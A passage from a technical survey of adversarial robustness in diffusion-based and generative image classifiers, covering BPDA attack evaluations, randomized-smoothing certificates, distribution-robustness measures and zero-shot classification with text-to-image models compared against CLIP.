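The main RDC results rely on BPDA, the method that failed so badly against DiffPure. Chen and colleagues chose it because each purification step already uses a gradient of the diffusion loss, so an exact attack needs second derivatives. Wesego and Rooshenas write out what this means for a purifier that takes plain gradient steps. A step x̂ − γ∇L(x̂) has the derivative

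I − γ∇²L(x̂)

where I is the identity matrix. BPDA keeps I and drops the rest.

Because of memory limits, Chen and colleagues could compute exact gradients only for an RDC with one purification step. It kept 69.53% accuracy under the exact attack and 69.92% under BPDA, a difference of two images. They conclude that BPDA is sufficient. This is good evidence for one step, but the standard RDC takes five, and the gradient terms that BPDA omits can compound from step to step. The extra steps also add about 6 points of robustness, which the one-step test does not check.

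The purifier's 8/255 limit favours BPDA because it keeps the output closer to the input than DiffPure does. But the attacker's changes are just as small, so the purifier can still greatly affect an attack.

Omitting the second derivatives greatly inflated the measured robustness of CLIPure, a 2025 method that also purifies by gradient steps. CLIPure has two versions, and its published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.0% for the one that uses a diffusion objective and 91.1% for the other. The original evaluation left the second derivatives out of the attack's gradient, apparently because of a default software setting. When Wesego and Rooshenas restored them, the robust accuracy of both versions fell to 0%. The mistake has much the same effect as the identity approximation that Chen and colleagues use deliberately.

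Some purifiers of this kind remain accurate under attack. In the same paper, Score-Opt, a 2023 method that also optimises the image with a diffusion model, kept 74% accuracy on 128 images under AutoAttack with gradients through the whole purification. Wesego and Rooshenas's own purifier kept 71% in that test, but 88% under their main attack, which used an approximate gradient. They list 71.68% for Chen and colleagues' purifier, which exactly matches the original figure, so they presumably quoted it rather than running a new test.

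Chen and colleagues tried several other attacks on the RDC. One searched for altered images that already had a low diffusion loss, so that purification would leave them unchanged. The RDC kept 77.54% accuracy, so this attack was weaker than BPDA. Another altered images to match the class scores of an image from a different class, which is how Tramèr and colleagues had broken other defences. Accuracy under this attack was 90.04%, slightly above the accuracy on unaltered images. These results do not strengthen the case for the RDC, because an attack that barely works provides little evidence about the defence.

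Their checks for gradient masking are more informative about the classifier than about the purifier. The gradients hardly varied between random runs and were about as large as those of adversarially trained networks. But a stable gradient can still point in a poor direction if the method that computes it leaves something out. As a control, they trained the multi-head network with an ordinary classification loss. It reached 82.48% test accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, so their attack can break a classifier with this architecture. A better control would be an RDC that looks robust but has a planted error. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend that researchers with unusual defences design their own version of that test.

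No independent group appears to have published a re-evaluation of the complete RDC. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reports strong results under AutoAttack for a classifier built from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, with additional training on labels. These results support the general approach, but they are for a different classifier. The 75.67% is therefore best read as an upper bound, since the true robust accuracy may be considerably lower, and the 35.94% for the plain diffusion classifier as a much more reliable figure.

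### The current yardstick

Adversarial training has also improved since the RDC's first tests. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if one is known. In April 2026, its leader for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was an adversarially trained network with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. It learned from 300 million synthetic images. AutoAttack alone can overestimate robustness. The second entry's accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% when the attack used BPDA to get around an unusual component.

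The RDC scores only 2 points higher than the current leader. With 512 test images, the 95% margin of error on its score is about ±3.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The RDC is also nearly 4 points less accurate on unaltered images. A slower version that makes a separate prediction for each label scored higher under attack (80.07%), but it takes 9.86 seconds per image, and the doubts about BPDA also apply to it.

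The RobustBench leaderboard cannot settle the matter because it excludes defences that use randomness or optimisation loops at test time, and the RDC uses both. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) explains that RobustBench excludes these defences because adaptive attacks often break them and evaluating them properly takes much more work.

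Another disadvantage of the RDC is the amount of computation it needs. *ADBM* (2024), a paper on a rival purifier that shares an author with the RDC paper, estimates that the RDC needs several hundred times as much computation as its own method. So far, diffusion models have had more practical success as a source of training images for discriminative networks than as classifiers. Huang and colleagues also trained a robust network to match the internal features of a diffusion model, which improved both robust and ordinary accuracy.

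### Why did the exact likelihood fail?

The exact-likelihood classifier and the plain diffusion classifier both compare labels using a network that predicts noise. Yet under L2 attacks of size 0.5, the exact-likelihood classifier had 0% accuracy and the plain diffusion classifier had 76.95%. Nobody has established why, but three explanations are worth comparing.

Of the three explanations, attack strength is the least likely for this pair. Attacks using exact gradients broke the exact-likelihood classifier, but AutoAttack could also use the plain diffusion classifier's gradient directly, since computing it requires no second derivatives. Weak attacks may well explain part of the RDC's additional robustness, because that comes from purification.

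The second possibility is that the bound is a better classification score than the likelihood. Chen and colleagues' account suggests the opposite, because they treat the gap between the two as a source of errors. They also found that using fewer noise levels lowered robust accuracy considerably but hardly affected ordinary accuracy, which they attributed to a weaker link between the loss and the log-likelihood. If closeness to the likelihood determined robustness, the exact-likelihood classifier should have been the most robust. However, the comparison is not quite direct, because that classifier uses the likelihood from a deterministic equation, whose density can differ from the one the diffusion loss bounds.

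Averaging over noise is the most plausible explanation, although it remains a conjecture. The diffusion loss adds fresh Gaussian noise to the image at every level and averages the resulting errors. This average changes only gradually as the image changes, at a rate that depends on the size of the change relative to the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 per pixel value, an L2 change of 0.5 shifts the noisy images by one standard deviation, while an L-infinity change of 8/255 can shift them by 3.5. This fits the plain classifier's much lower accuracy under L-infinity attacks, though any classifier would do worse against larger perturbations. Chen and colleagues later used the same smoothing effect to derive robustness guarantees.

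The exact likelihood does not average over noisy copies of the image in this way. Its calculation follows a single path starting at the unaltered or attacked image and adds up derivatives of the network's output along the way. These derivatives can change sharply even where the output does not. On this account, robustness drops with fewer noise levels because there is less averaging. One difficulty for this account is that the smoothing is weakest at low noise levels, which carry the most weight in Chen and colleagues' ideal classifier.

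The two classifiers also use separately trained networks, so differences in training could matter. A direct test would attack both scores on one network, using the same images and limits. Chen and colleagues computed both scores from their own model, but only to detect corrupted images. Both scores separated noisy and blurred images from ordinary ones but had trouble with fog and frost.

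## Guarantees: how much change a prediction provably survives

Measured robust accuracy can fall when someone finds a stronger attack, as happened with deep Bayes and DiffPure. A proof removes this risk because it covers every perturbation up to a given size, including those that no known attack can find, so gradient masking can't inflate the guarantee.

A certified radius is a distance R such that no change to the input smaller than R can alter the predicted label. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Analysis by Synthesis (ABS) had a certified radius for handwritten digits.

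### Randomized smoothing

The most widely used certificate for large networks works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, lets a base classifier f label each noisy copy, and returns the most common label:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ∼ N(0, σ²I)

Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the label of g cannot change within an L2 distance of

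R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

If σ = 0.25, p_A = 99% and p_B = 1%, then R = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 0.58.

The formula holds because a perturbation only moves the centre of the noise cloud, and the old and new clouds largely overlap. In the worst case, f has a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation, and all its errors lie on the side the attacker moves towards. With two classes, a move of length d then lowers the share of correct votes from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The proof uses no information about f except p_A. Cohen and colleagues also showed that no larger radius can be proved from the vote shares alone.

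Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so one uses a lower confidence bound estimated from a sample of noisy copies. The guarantee therefore has a small, chosen probability of being wrong. The sample size also limits the radius. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p_A is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a maximum radius of 0.80 at σ = 0.25. With 100,000 copies, the maximum is 0.95. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. Published tables usually show the result for the best noise level at each radius, so a single row can describe two or three different classifiers.

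### A limit on how fast a diffusion classifier can change

*Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) derives a guarantee for the plain diffusion classifier, which is the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC) without its purification step. The classifier's score for a label is an average over Gaussian noise added to the image. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy images only slightly, and the network's outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the average can change only at a limited rate, even if the network's outputs change abruptly. This maximum rate is proportional to the sum of w_t/σ_t over the noise levels, where w_t is the weight of a level and σ_t is its noise. Dividing the gap between the two highest class scores by twice the maximum rate gives a certified radius.

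The resulting radii are tiny. Even if the classifier were completely certain of every label, the formula could not certify a radius above 0.39. The proof seems to understate the rate by a factor of √2, in which case the limit is about 0.28. With the original weights, the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.0002. The bound is loose because it assumes that the scores change at the maximum rate along the whole path from the original image to the altered one.

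Low noise levels reduce the radius most, since they smooth the least. Giving all levels equal weight raised the average radius to 0.009, and dropping those with σ_t up to 0.5 raised it to 0.156. But Chen and colleagues warn that the reweighted classifier may actually be less robust, because it has to classify noisier images.

The maximum rate does not grow with the number of pixels. They also take this as a sign of inherent robustness, but it is weak evidence. The rate stays constant because they divide the loss by the number of values in the image, which shrinks the gap between classes by the same factor. They note that such rescaling leaves the certified radius unchanged.

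### Classifying noisy images

Randomized smoothing gives larger radii because it uses the vote shares for each image instead of one worst-case rate for all images. However, the base classifier has to recognise noisy images, which ordinary classifiers do badly, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) points out. Diffusion models are trained on noisy images, but the usual diffusion classifier scores only clean ones. Chen and colleagues therefore derived an evidence lower bound for log p(x_τ|y), where x_τ is an image with noise level τ. This bound sums only over noise levels above τ.

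Their best classifier uses an approximation to this bound. The network first estimates the clean image from x_τ without a label. The classifier then adds further noise to x_τ, and for each label the network predicts the clean image from this noisier version. The vote goes to the label whose predictions come closest to the first estimate:

score(y) = −Σ_{t>τ} w_t ‖h(x_τ, σ_τ) − h(x_t, σ_t, y)‖²

where h is the network's estimate of the clean image. Chen and colleagues show that this works like an ensemble of classifiers that follow the bound exactly. With 100 noise levels, it certified 50.8% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.75, compared with 35.7% for the exact version.

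These scores may no longer closely represent likelihoods. Chen and colleagues found that the ordinary diffusion classifier correctly classified 94.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images with the weights used to train the diffusion model, but only 44.5% with the weights that make its loss a true bound on the likelihood. They found the same problem with the exact bound for noisy images and had to adjust its weights by hand.

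### Certified accuracy and its cost

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) also uses a diffusion model for smoothing, but only as a denoiser. The model cleans each noisy copy in a single step, and a discriminative network then labels the result. Denoising over many random steps made the images sharper but worse for classification, since the model tended to invent details. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning means that the discriminative network was trained further on denoised images.

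| Classifier | Parameters | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier, 1,000 noise levels | 55 million | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |
| Denoiser + Wide-ResNet | 86 million | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| Denoiser + fine-tuned Wide-ResNet | 86 million | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
| Denoiser + fine-tuned vision transformer, extra data | 137 million | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

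The fairest comparison is with the fine-tuned Wide-ResNet, which was also trained only on CIFAR-10. The generative classifier beats it by 5 to 7 percentage points up to radius 0.75, with fewer parameters. Its 1.8-point lead at radius 1.0 is well within the margin of error, since Chen and colleagues tested only 512 images. They also drew 10,000 noisy copies per image, while Carlini and colleagues drew 100,000, which puts the generative classifier at a disadvantage. At radius 0.75 and σ = 0.25, at least 99.87% of the votes have to agree, so very few of the 10,000 can differ.

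The generative classifier is ahead on CIFAR-10 with equal data and a model no larger, but not with equal computation. Multiplying the numbers of noisy copies, noise levels and classes gives 100 million network evaluations per image for the generative classifier, and the paper reports ten times as many. The denoiser needs 100,000, and the discriminative network needs another 100,000. With 100 noise levels instead of 1,000, the generative classifier's lead shrinks to 4.0 points at radius 0.25 and 1.3 points at 0.75, and it falls 1.2 points behind at 1.0.

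On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues shrank the photographs to 64 × 64 pixels because they had no larger diffusion model that takes a label. Their classifier certified 46.3%, 38.3%, 35.2% and 32.8% at the same four radii, using 1,000 noisy copies per image. In their test at this resolution, the denoising method with a ResNet-50 certified 37.5%, 30.7% and 24.6% at the first three radii. Carlini and colleagues certified more at full resolution, 71.1% at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at 1.0, but their two networks had 857 million parameters in total and the classifier was trained on extra data. No comparison between models of equal size exists for full-resolution photographs.

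Certifying one small ImageNet photograph took about 28 hours on a single GPU, even though the algorithm discards unlikely classes early, which makes it 30 times faster than scoring every class. At this rate, 512 images would take more than a year and a half of GPU time. By contrast, *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with the original smoothing method at over 1,500 GPU-hours, or roughly two minutes per image.

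These certificates apply to the smoothed classifier, not to the RDC. They also protect mainly against L2 changes. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.5 rules out L-infinity attacks only up to about 2.3/255, far below the usual 8/255. Still, no future attack can push the smoothed classifier's robust accuracy on those 512 images much below 70.7% at an L2 radius of 0.5. Most of that accuracy comes from smoothing, since a smoothed discriminative network reaches 63.8%.

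### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Some newer certificates need no sampling. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) is a discriminative network in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, so the gap between its outputs gives a certified radius after one pass, with no probability of error. The bound for the plain diffusion classifier uses the same type of argument, but LipNeXt's design keeps its bound tight.

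On CIFAR-10, a LipNeXt network with 512 million parameters, trained partly on images generated by a diffusion model, certified 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% of images at radii of 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. The smoothed diffusion classifier certifies more images at radius 0.5 than this network does at 0.28. On ImageNet, a LipNeXt network with 2 billion parameters certified 22.4% at radius 1.0, compared with 54.3% for the denoising method. Smoothing currently certifies more images, but LipNeXt takes far less compute to run.

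*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the noise level can vary between images instead of being fixed for all of them, as long as it stays constant within each image's certified radius. A second network chooses the level, and it is also smoothed, so that small changes to the image provably cannot alter the choice. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. In relative terms, the method certified 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% more CIFAR-10 images at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 than earlier methods with variable noise, and it took about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. The experiments use a denoiser and a discriminative network, but the theorem allows any base classifier, including a generative one.

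Other work tries to reduce the computation required. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports better results than classical smoothing with a fraction of the computation used by diffusion-based methods, and *RRISE* trains a network to predict the vote shares directly. According to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), smoothing can still certify only small changes, and it lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

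### Changing the distribution instead of the input

A certified radius is how far an input can move with a guarantee that a fixed classifier's prediction stays the same. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, instead keep the input fixed and ask how far the learned distribution p(x, y) could be from the truth before the prediction would change. This addresses learning errors and distribution shift, not attacks.

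The two measures can give opposite results. In the earlier Gaussian example, the input x = 40 lies 38 units from the boundary, so its certified radius is very large. But both classes have almost no density there. If even a tiny share of the first class really lay near 40, the correct label would change, so the prediction has almost no robustness to errors in the distribution.

To define the measure, Detavernier and De Bock surround the learned distribution with a set of alternatives that grows with a number δ. At δ = 0 the set contains only the learned distribution. The robustness value of a prediction is the smallest δ at which some distribution in the set gives another class. They use three kinds of set:

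- ε-contamination replaces a share δ of the distribution with any other distribution.
- Total variation moves at most a share δ of the probability from some outcomes to others.
- The χ²-divergence limits the squared changes in probability, each divided by the original probability.

For naive Bayes, they apply such changes separately to the class proportions and to the distribution of each feature within each class. In the worst case, each observed feature gets its lowest allowed probability under the predicted class and its highest under a rival class, and the class proportions shift in the rival's favour. The predicted class's lead can only shrink as δ grows, so a standard root-finding method can find the δ at which the lead reaches zero. The smallest such δ over all rivals is the robustness value.

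A classifier can become more confident in a prediction without the prediction becoming more robust. Suppose two classes are equally common, and an observed feature has probability 0.8 under the predicted class and 0.3 under the other. If only the feature probabilities may change, each by at most δ in total variation, the prediction cannot change as long as 0.8 − δ > 0.3 + δ, so its robustness value is 0.25. A second observed feature with the same probabilities raises the classifier's confidence from 73% to 88%, but the robustness value stays at 0.25 because the worst case changes the probabilities of both features.

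A generative forest is a mixture of decision trees, each of which defines a joint distribution over the features and the class. Here the changes are to the branch weights. The algorithm works upwards from the leaves, choosing at each node the allowed weights that most favour the rival class.

Detavernier and De Bock tested whether robust predictions are more often correct on 11 small tabular datasets of 323 to 3,000 examples each. They rejected the least robust predictions and measured accuracy on the rest, then compared this with rejecting the predictions with the lowest class probability. The table shows average accuracy using the measure that gave the best overall results for each type of model, which was χ²-divergence for naive Bayes and total variation for the forests.

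| Share rejected | Naive Bayes, by robustness | Naive Bayes, by class probability | Forest, by robustness | Forest, by class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.2% | 82.2% | 84.0% | 83.8% |
| 25% | 85.3% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 85.3% |
| 75% | 91.6% | 91.1% | 89.8% | 84.2% |
| 90% | 93.1% | 91.6% | 90.5% | 81.4% |

The difference is small for naive Bayes. It is large for the forests because their most robust predictions are more reliable than the others, but their most confident ones are not. The last row is less certain than the rest because each test set had at most 500 examples, so rejecting 90% leaves 50 or fewer.

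Measures based on ten retrained copies of the classifier did about as well. One of them reached 91.7% for the forests in the last row, slightly above the robustness value. Detavernier and De Bock do not name a best measure, but the robustness value needs no retraining. They did not test it under distribution shift in these experiments, but they cite their own earlier work, in which robustness values did particularly well under shift.

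## Text-to-image models as zero-shot classifiers

The diffusion classifiers in the certification tests had learned from labelled images of the classes they had to recognise. Text-to-image models learn from captioned images from the web, and they can also work as zero-shot classifiers, which get no labelled training images for the task. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with Stable Diffusion in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, and Clark and Jaini (2023) did so with Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*.

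### One prompt per class

The classifier turns each class name into a prompt, such as "a photo of a Samoyed, a type of pet", and picks the prompt with the lowest diffusion loss, as the Robust Diffusion Classifier does to pick a label. Imagen computes the loss on pixels, while Stable Diffusion computes it on a compressed version of the image that a separate encoder produces.

The loss is hard to estimate because it depends so much on the random noise. For a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog, Li's group found that the prediction error varied far more from one draw of noise to the next than between the prompts "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed". Even thousands of draws per prompt would not separate the classes reliably. They therefore use the same noise levels and the same draws for every prompt and compare prompts a and b by the average difference

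(1/N) Σᵢ [ ‖ε_θ(x_i, t_i, a) − ε_i‖² − ‖ε_θ(x_i, t_i, b) − ε_i‖² ]

where x_i is the image with noise ε_i at level t_i. Most of the variation is common to both terms and cancels. Suppose each error has a standard deviation of 10, and the errors for the two prompts have a correlation of 0.99. With separate draws, the difference has a standard deviation of 14.1. With shared draws it is 1.4, so a hundredth of the samples gives the same precision. Clark and Jaini measured about that saving for Imagen on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes.

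Dropping unlikely classes early cut their computation by another factor of 8 to 10. After at least 20 draws, they discard a class if a paired t-test shows that it is very unlikely to overtake the best-scoring class. Li and colleagues instead drop classes in fixed stages. For pet breeds, they try every breed 25 times, keep the best five and try those 225 more times.

Classifying one pet photograph this way takes 18 seconds on a single GPU. A photograph from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, takes about 1,000 seconds and 100,000 evaluations of the network. Using a discriminative network to narrow the classes to 20 first cuts the time to 150 seconds and raises accuracy from 61.4% to 62.6%.

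Neither method is quite zero-shot. Clark and Jaini give noise level t the weight exp(−7t), which they designed to resemble weights learned from CIFAR-100 labels. Li and colleagues weight all levels equally but choose between squared and absolute errors for each dataset, which adds about 4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and on a flower dataset.

In both papers, the weights that make the loss a bound on the likelihood give lower classification accuracy. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects and animals, Imagen reached 62.0% accuracy with these weights and 68.9% with hand-designed ones. The smoothed diffusion classifiers showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10, so the best score for classification is again not the best estimate of the likelihood.

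### Accuracy beside CLIP

The natural comparison is with CLIP, a discriminative zero-shot model from OpenAI. Its image and text encoders are trained together so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. To classify an image, CLIP picks the class whose prompt vector is closest to the image's vector. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction. The table shows results from Li and colleagues. ObjectNet contains household objects in unusual positions and settings.

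| Zero-shot classifier | Food | CIFAR-10 | Pets | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 77.7% | 88.5% | 87.3% | 61.4% | 43.4% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 81.1% | 75.6% | 85.4% | 58.2% | 40.0% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-H/14 | 92.7% | 97.3% | 94.6% | 76.8% | 69.2% |

"Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier" describes its classifier as competitive with OpenCLIP, but its accuracy is 15 points lower on ImageNet and 26 points lower on ObjectNet. The classifier uses Stable Diffusion 2.0, which has the same text encoder as this OpenCLIP model, so a weaker grasp of the prompts cannot easily explain the gap. Training data may explain part of it, because Stable Diffusion's developers filtered out small and unattractive images, and only about 3% of the ImageNet test images would have passed the filter.

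In Clark and Jaini's tests, Imagen was more accurate than a large CLIP model on CIFAR-100 (84.3% to 68.6%) and house numbers (62.7% to 21.5%), but less accurate on pets and food. On ImageNet, Imagen reached 62.7% and CLIP reached 63.4% on photographs shrunk to Imagen's input size of 64 × 64 pixels. Shrinking the photographs is a simple distribution shift, and it lowered Stable Diffusion's accuracy by 27 points, from 61.9% to 34.6%, and CLIP's by 12 points, from 75.1% at its normal resolution.

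### Shifted versions of ImageNet

These models differ in training data, so Li and colleagues also built a classifier from the Diffusion Transformer (DiT), a diffusion model that takes a class label as input and was trained only on ImageNet. They compared it with discriminative networks trained on the same images. ImageNetV2 is a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original test set. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies, so that network scores zero on it.

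| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT, 256 × 256 pixels | 77.5% | 20.0% | 32.1% | 64.6% |
| DiT, 512 × 512 pixels | 79.1% | 30.2% | 33.9% | 66.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 0.0% | 36.4% | 63.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.7% | 4.7% | 39.1% | 65.5% |
| Vision transformer, L/32 | 77.9% | 11.9% | 32.1% | 64.4% |
| Vision transformer, B/16 | 81.2% | 20.8% | 39.9% | 69.6% |

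On ImageNet-A, they measured DiT's effective robustness at 15 to 25 points relative to a curve fitted to many discriminative networks. They knew of no earlier method that had achieved a significant gain without extra training data. However, DiT showed no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. On ObjectNet, even the high-resolution version scores 5 points lower than ResNet-101, although it is more accurate than ResNet-101 on ordinary photographs.

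Li's group acknowledge that the way ImageNet-A was made favours any model whose errors differ from those of a ResNet-50. This also benefits vision transformers such as ViT-L/32, which is only slightly more accurate than ResNet-101 on ordinary photographs but scores 7 points higher on ImageNet-A. Resolution matters too, since doubling the width and height of DiT's images added 10 points to its score.

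Later tests of DiT at 256 × 256 pixels found a smaller advantage. In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen and colleagues measured 16.2% accuracy for DiT on a 100-class part of ImageNet-A, against 14.4% to 21.7% for three vision transformers. In *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026) found 13.3% for a smaller DiT and 16.6% for a vision transformer of similar size. Most of these transformers were also more accurate on ordinary photographs, so DiT may still have a little effective robustness, but an advantage of 15 to 25 points looks exceptional.

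DiT did better on sketches, classifying 53.7% correctly in the test by Chen and colleagues, more than any of the four ResNets (44% to 50%) and about as many as the best transformer. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of objects, it scored 38.3%, below every discriminative network in the comparison. Each test used about 1,000 images, so differences of 2 or 3 points mean little, but DiT's lead over the ResNets on sketches and its shortfall on ImageNet-R are both larger than that.

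### Shape, texture and human errors

In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) compared text-to-image models with people on 17 sets of altered images. They tested Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti, an autoregressive model, which generates an image piece by piece. The human data came from 90 observers and 85,120 trials. Five of the image sets contain sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, images in the style of paintings, and images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The other twelve apply distortions such as blur, noise or rotation at several strengths.

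How a classifier labels an image of a cat with elephant skin shows whether it relies on shape or texture. Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. People score 96% on average.

Error consistency measures whether two observers fail on the same images. If c is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and e is the share expected by chance, then

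κ = (c − e) / (1 − e)

Two observers who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 71%, κ is 0.31.

| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, 1 prompt per class | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
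| CLIP, 80 prompts per class | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B, trained on 4 billion images | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained with diffusion noise | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with diffusion noise | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

Jaini and colleagues describe the accuracy of Imagen and Stable Diffusion as close to human level. That is true on average, but both did much worse than people on rotated images, and Imagen also struggled with images whose coarse structure had been removed. Some discriminative classifiers are at least as accurate as Imagen. CLIP matches it when averaging over 80 prompts, and ViT-22B, a very large discriminative network, is much more accurate.

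Shape bias is the more distinctive result, but it excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. Clark and Jaini found that Imagen named the correct shape in 84.4% of images where the two conflict. Together with a shape bias of 99%, this suggests that it chose the texture about 1% of the time and something else about 15% of the time.

Imagen's errors also most closely match people's, a result similar to the success of Analysis by Synthesis on controversial digits. However, its lead over CLIP is only 0.03, and Stable Diffusion's errors match people's no better than ViT-22B's do. Shape bias may produce part of the match. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) reports that, on images with conflicting shape and texture, κ was 0.07 for a network with a shape bias of 21% and 0.20 for one with a shape bias of 81%.

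### What else could explain the preference for shape

In the ResNet-50 rows, which serve as a control, adding diffusion-style noise to the training images of an ordinary discriminative network raised its shape bias from 21% to 57%. Adding noise at test time as well raised it to 78%. Noise obscures fine texture before it obscures outlines, so a network trained on noisy images has to rely more on shape. Jaini and colleagues conclude that diffusion-style training is a crucial factor in shape bias. Accuracy on the altered images was 56% with standard training and 57% with noisy training, but fell to 43% when noise was also added at test time. A classifier can therefore develop a preference for shape without being generative and without becoming more accurate under shift.

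Noise cannot be the whole explanation, because Parti is not a diffusion model and still has a shape bias of 92%. Training data could also contribute. Imagen was trained on about 860 million captioned images, and a collection of that size very probably includes sketches, paintings and stylised animals. These tests may therefore involve little distribution shift for Imagen, whereas ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet photographs.

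The models also differ in size and text encoder. Stable Diffusion has 0.9 billion parameters, Imagen 2 billion and ViT-22B 22 billion. Imagen uses T5, a language model trained on text alone, while this version of Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's encoder. Prompts affect the results too. Using 80 prompts per class instead of one lowered CLIP's shape bias by 23 points and raised its accuracy by 16. Jaini's group gave each generative model one prompt per class, so the fairest comparison is with CLIP's one-prompt row. In that comparison, Imagen and Stable Diffusion are clearly ahead on shape bias and accuracy, but Parti is only 3 points more accurate.

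These comparisons therefore describe particular models well but provide little evidence about generative classification in general. Isolating its effect would require a generative and a discriminative model with the same data, size, text encoder and exposure to noise, which Clark and Jaini explain would be very expensive to train.

### Attacks on Stable Diffusion classifiers

*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* tests the Stable Diffusion 2.0 classifier from Li's group on 1,024 adversarially attacked CIFAR-10 images, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 (about 13/255). It also tests a second version, trained briefly on attacked images with their correct labels.

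| Classifier | Unaltered images | PGD, L-infinity | AutoAttack, L-infinity | AutoAttack, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 37.5% |
| WideResNet-50 | 98.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| Stable Diffusion | 89.4% | 42.3% | 79.5% | 81.2% |
| Stable Diffusion, trained on attacks | – | 70.0% | 82.8% | 86.1% |

The paper presents these as white-box results, but they are white-box only for the ResNet-50, because all the perturbations were computed on that network and the altered images were then given to the other classifiers. No attack used gradients through Stable Diffusion or averaged over its random noise, so the results measure only how well perturbations transfer from a discriminative network to a diffusion model.

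It is a warning sign that AutoAttack left 79.5% accuracy while PGD left 42.3%, because AutoAttack should do at least as much damage. This can easily happen with transferred images, since an attack that works better on the ResNet-50 doesn't necessarily produce images that fool another model. Also, the L2 limit was 0.05, which is a tenth of the usual limit if pixels run from 0 to 1.

The transferred PGD images did fool WideResNet-50 every time, so Stable Diffusion evidently shares fewer weaknesses with the ResNet-50 than another discriminative network does. The deep Bayes classifiers had the same advantage, but it did not protect GBZ when Tramèr and colleagues attacked it directly.

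The extra training adds little evidence of robustness. The second version learned from perturbations made with the same ResNet-50 that produced the test perturbations, and the researchers stopped its training when test accuracy peaked. With more training its accuracy fell, and under the L-infinity limit it fell below that of the original classifier.

A proper white-box attack would follow the gradient of the difference between two prompts' losses, through the diffusion network and the image encoder, and average it over many draws of noise. Classifying one CIFAR-10 image takes 2,750 network evaluations, so 40 attack steps with that many evaluations each would take 110,000, although an attacker could probably manage with fewer draws per step. The plain diffusion classifier kept only about 36% accuracy at 8/255 when AutoAttack could use its gradient, so Stable Diffusion's 79.5% at a larger perturbation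 limit is more likely due to a weaker attack than to a stronger classifier.

The image encoder may be easier to attack, because it is an ordinary neural network and the diffusion model receives only its output. An attacker could look for a small change to a cat image that makes its compressed version resemble a dog's. Tramèr and colleagues used the same approach to defeat the deep Bayes classifier that worked on VGG16 features.

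### Composition and unfamiliar images

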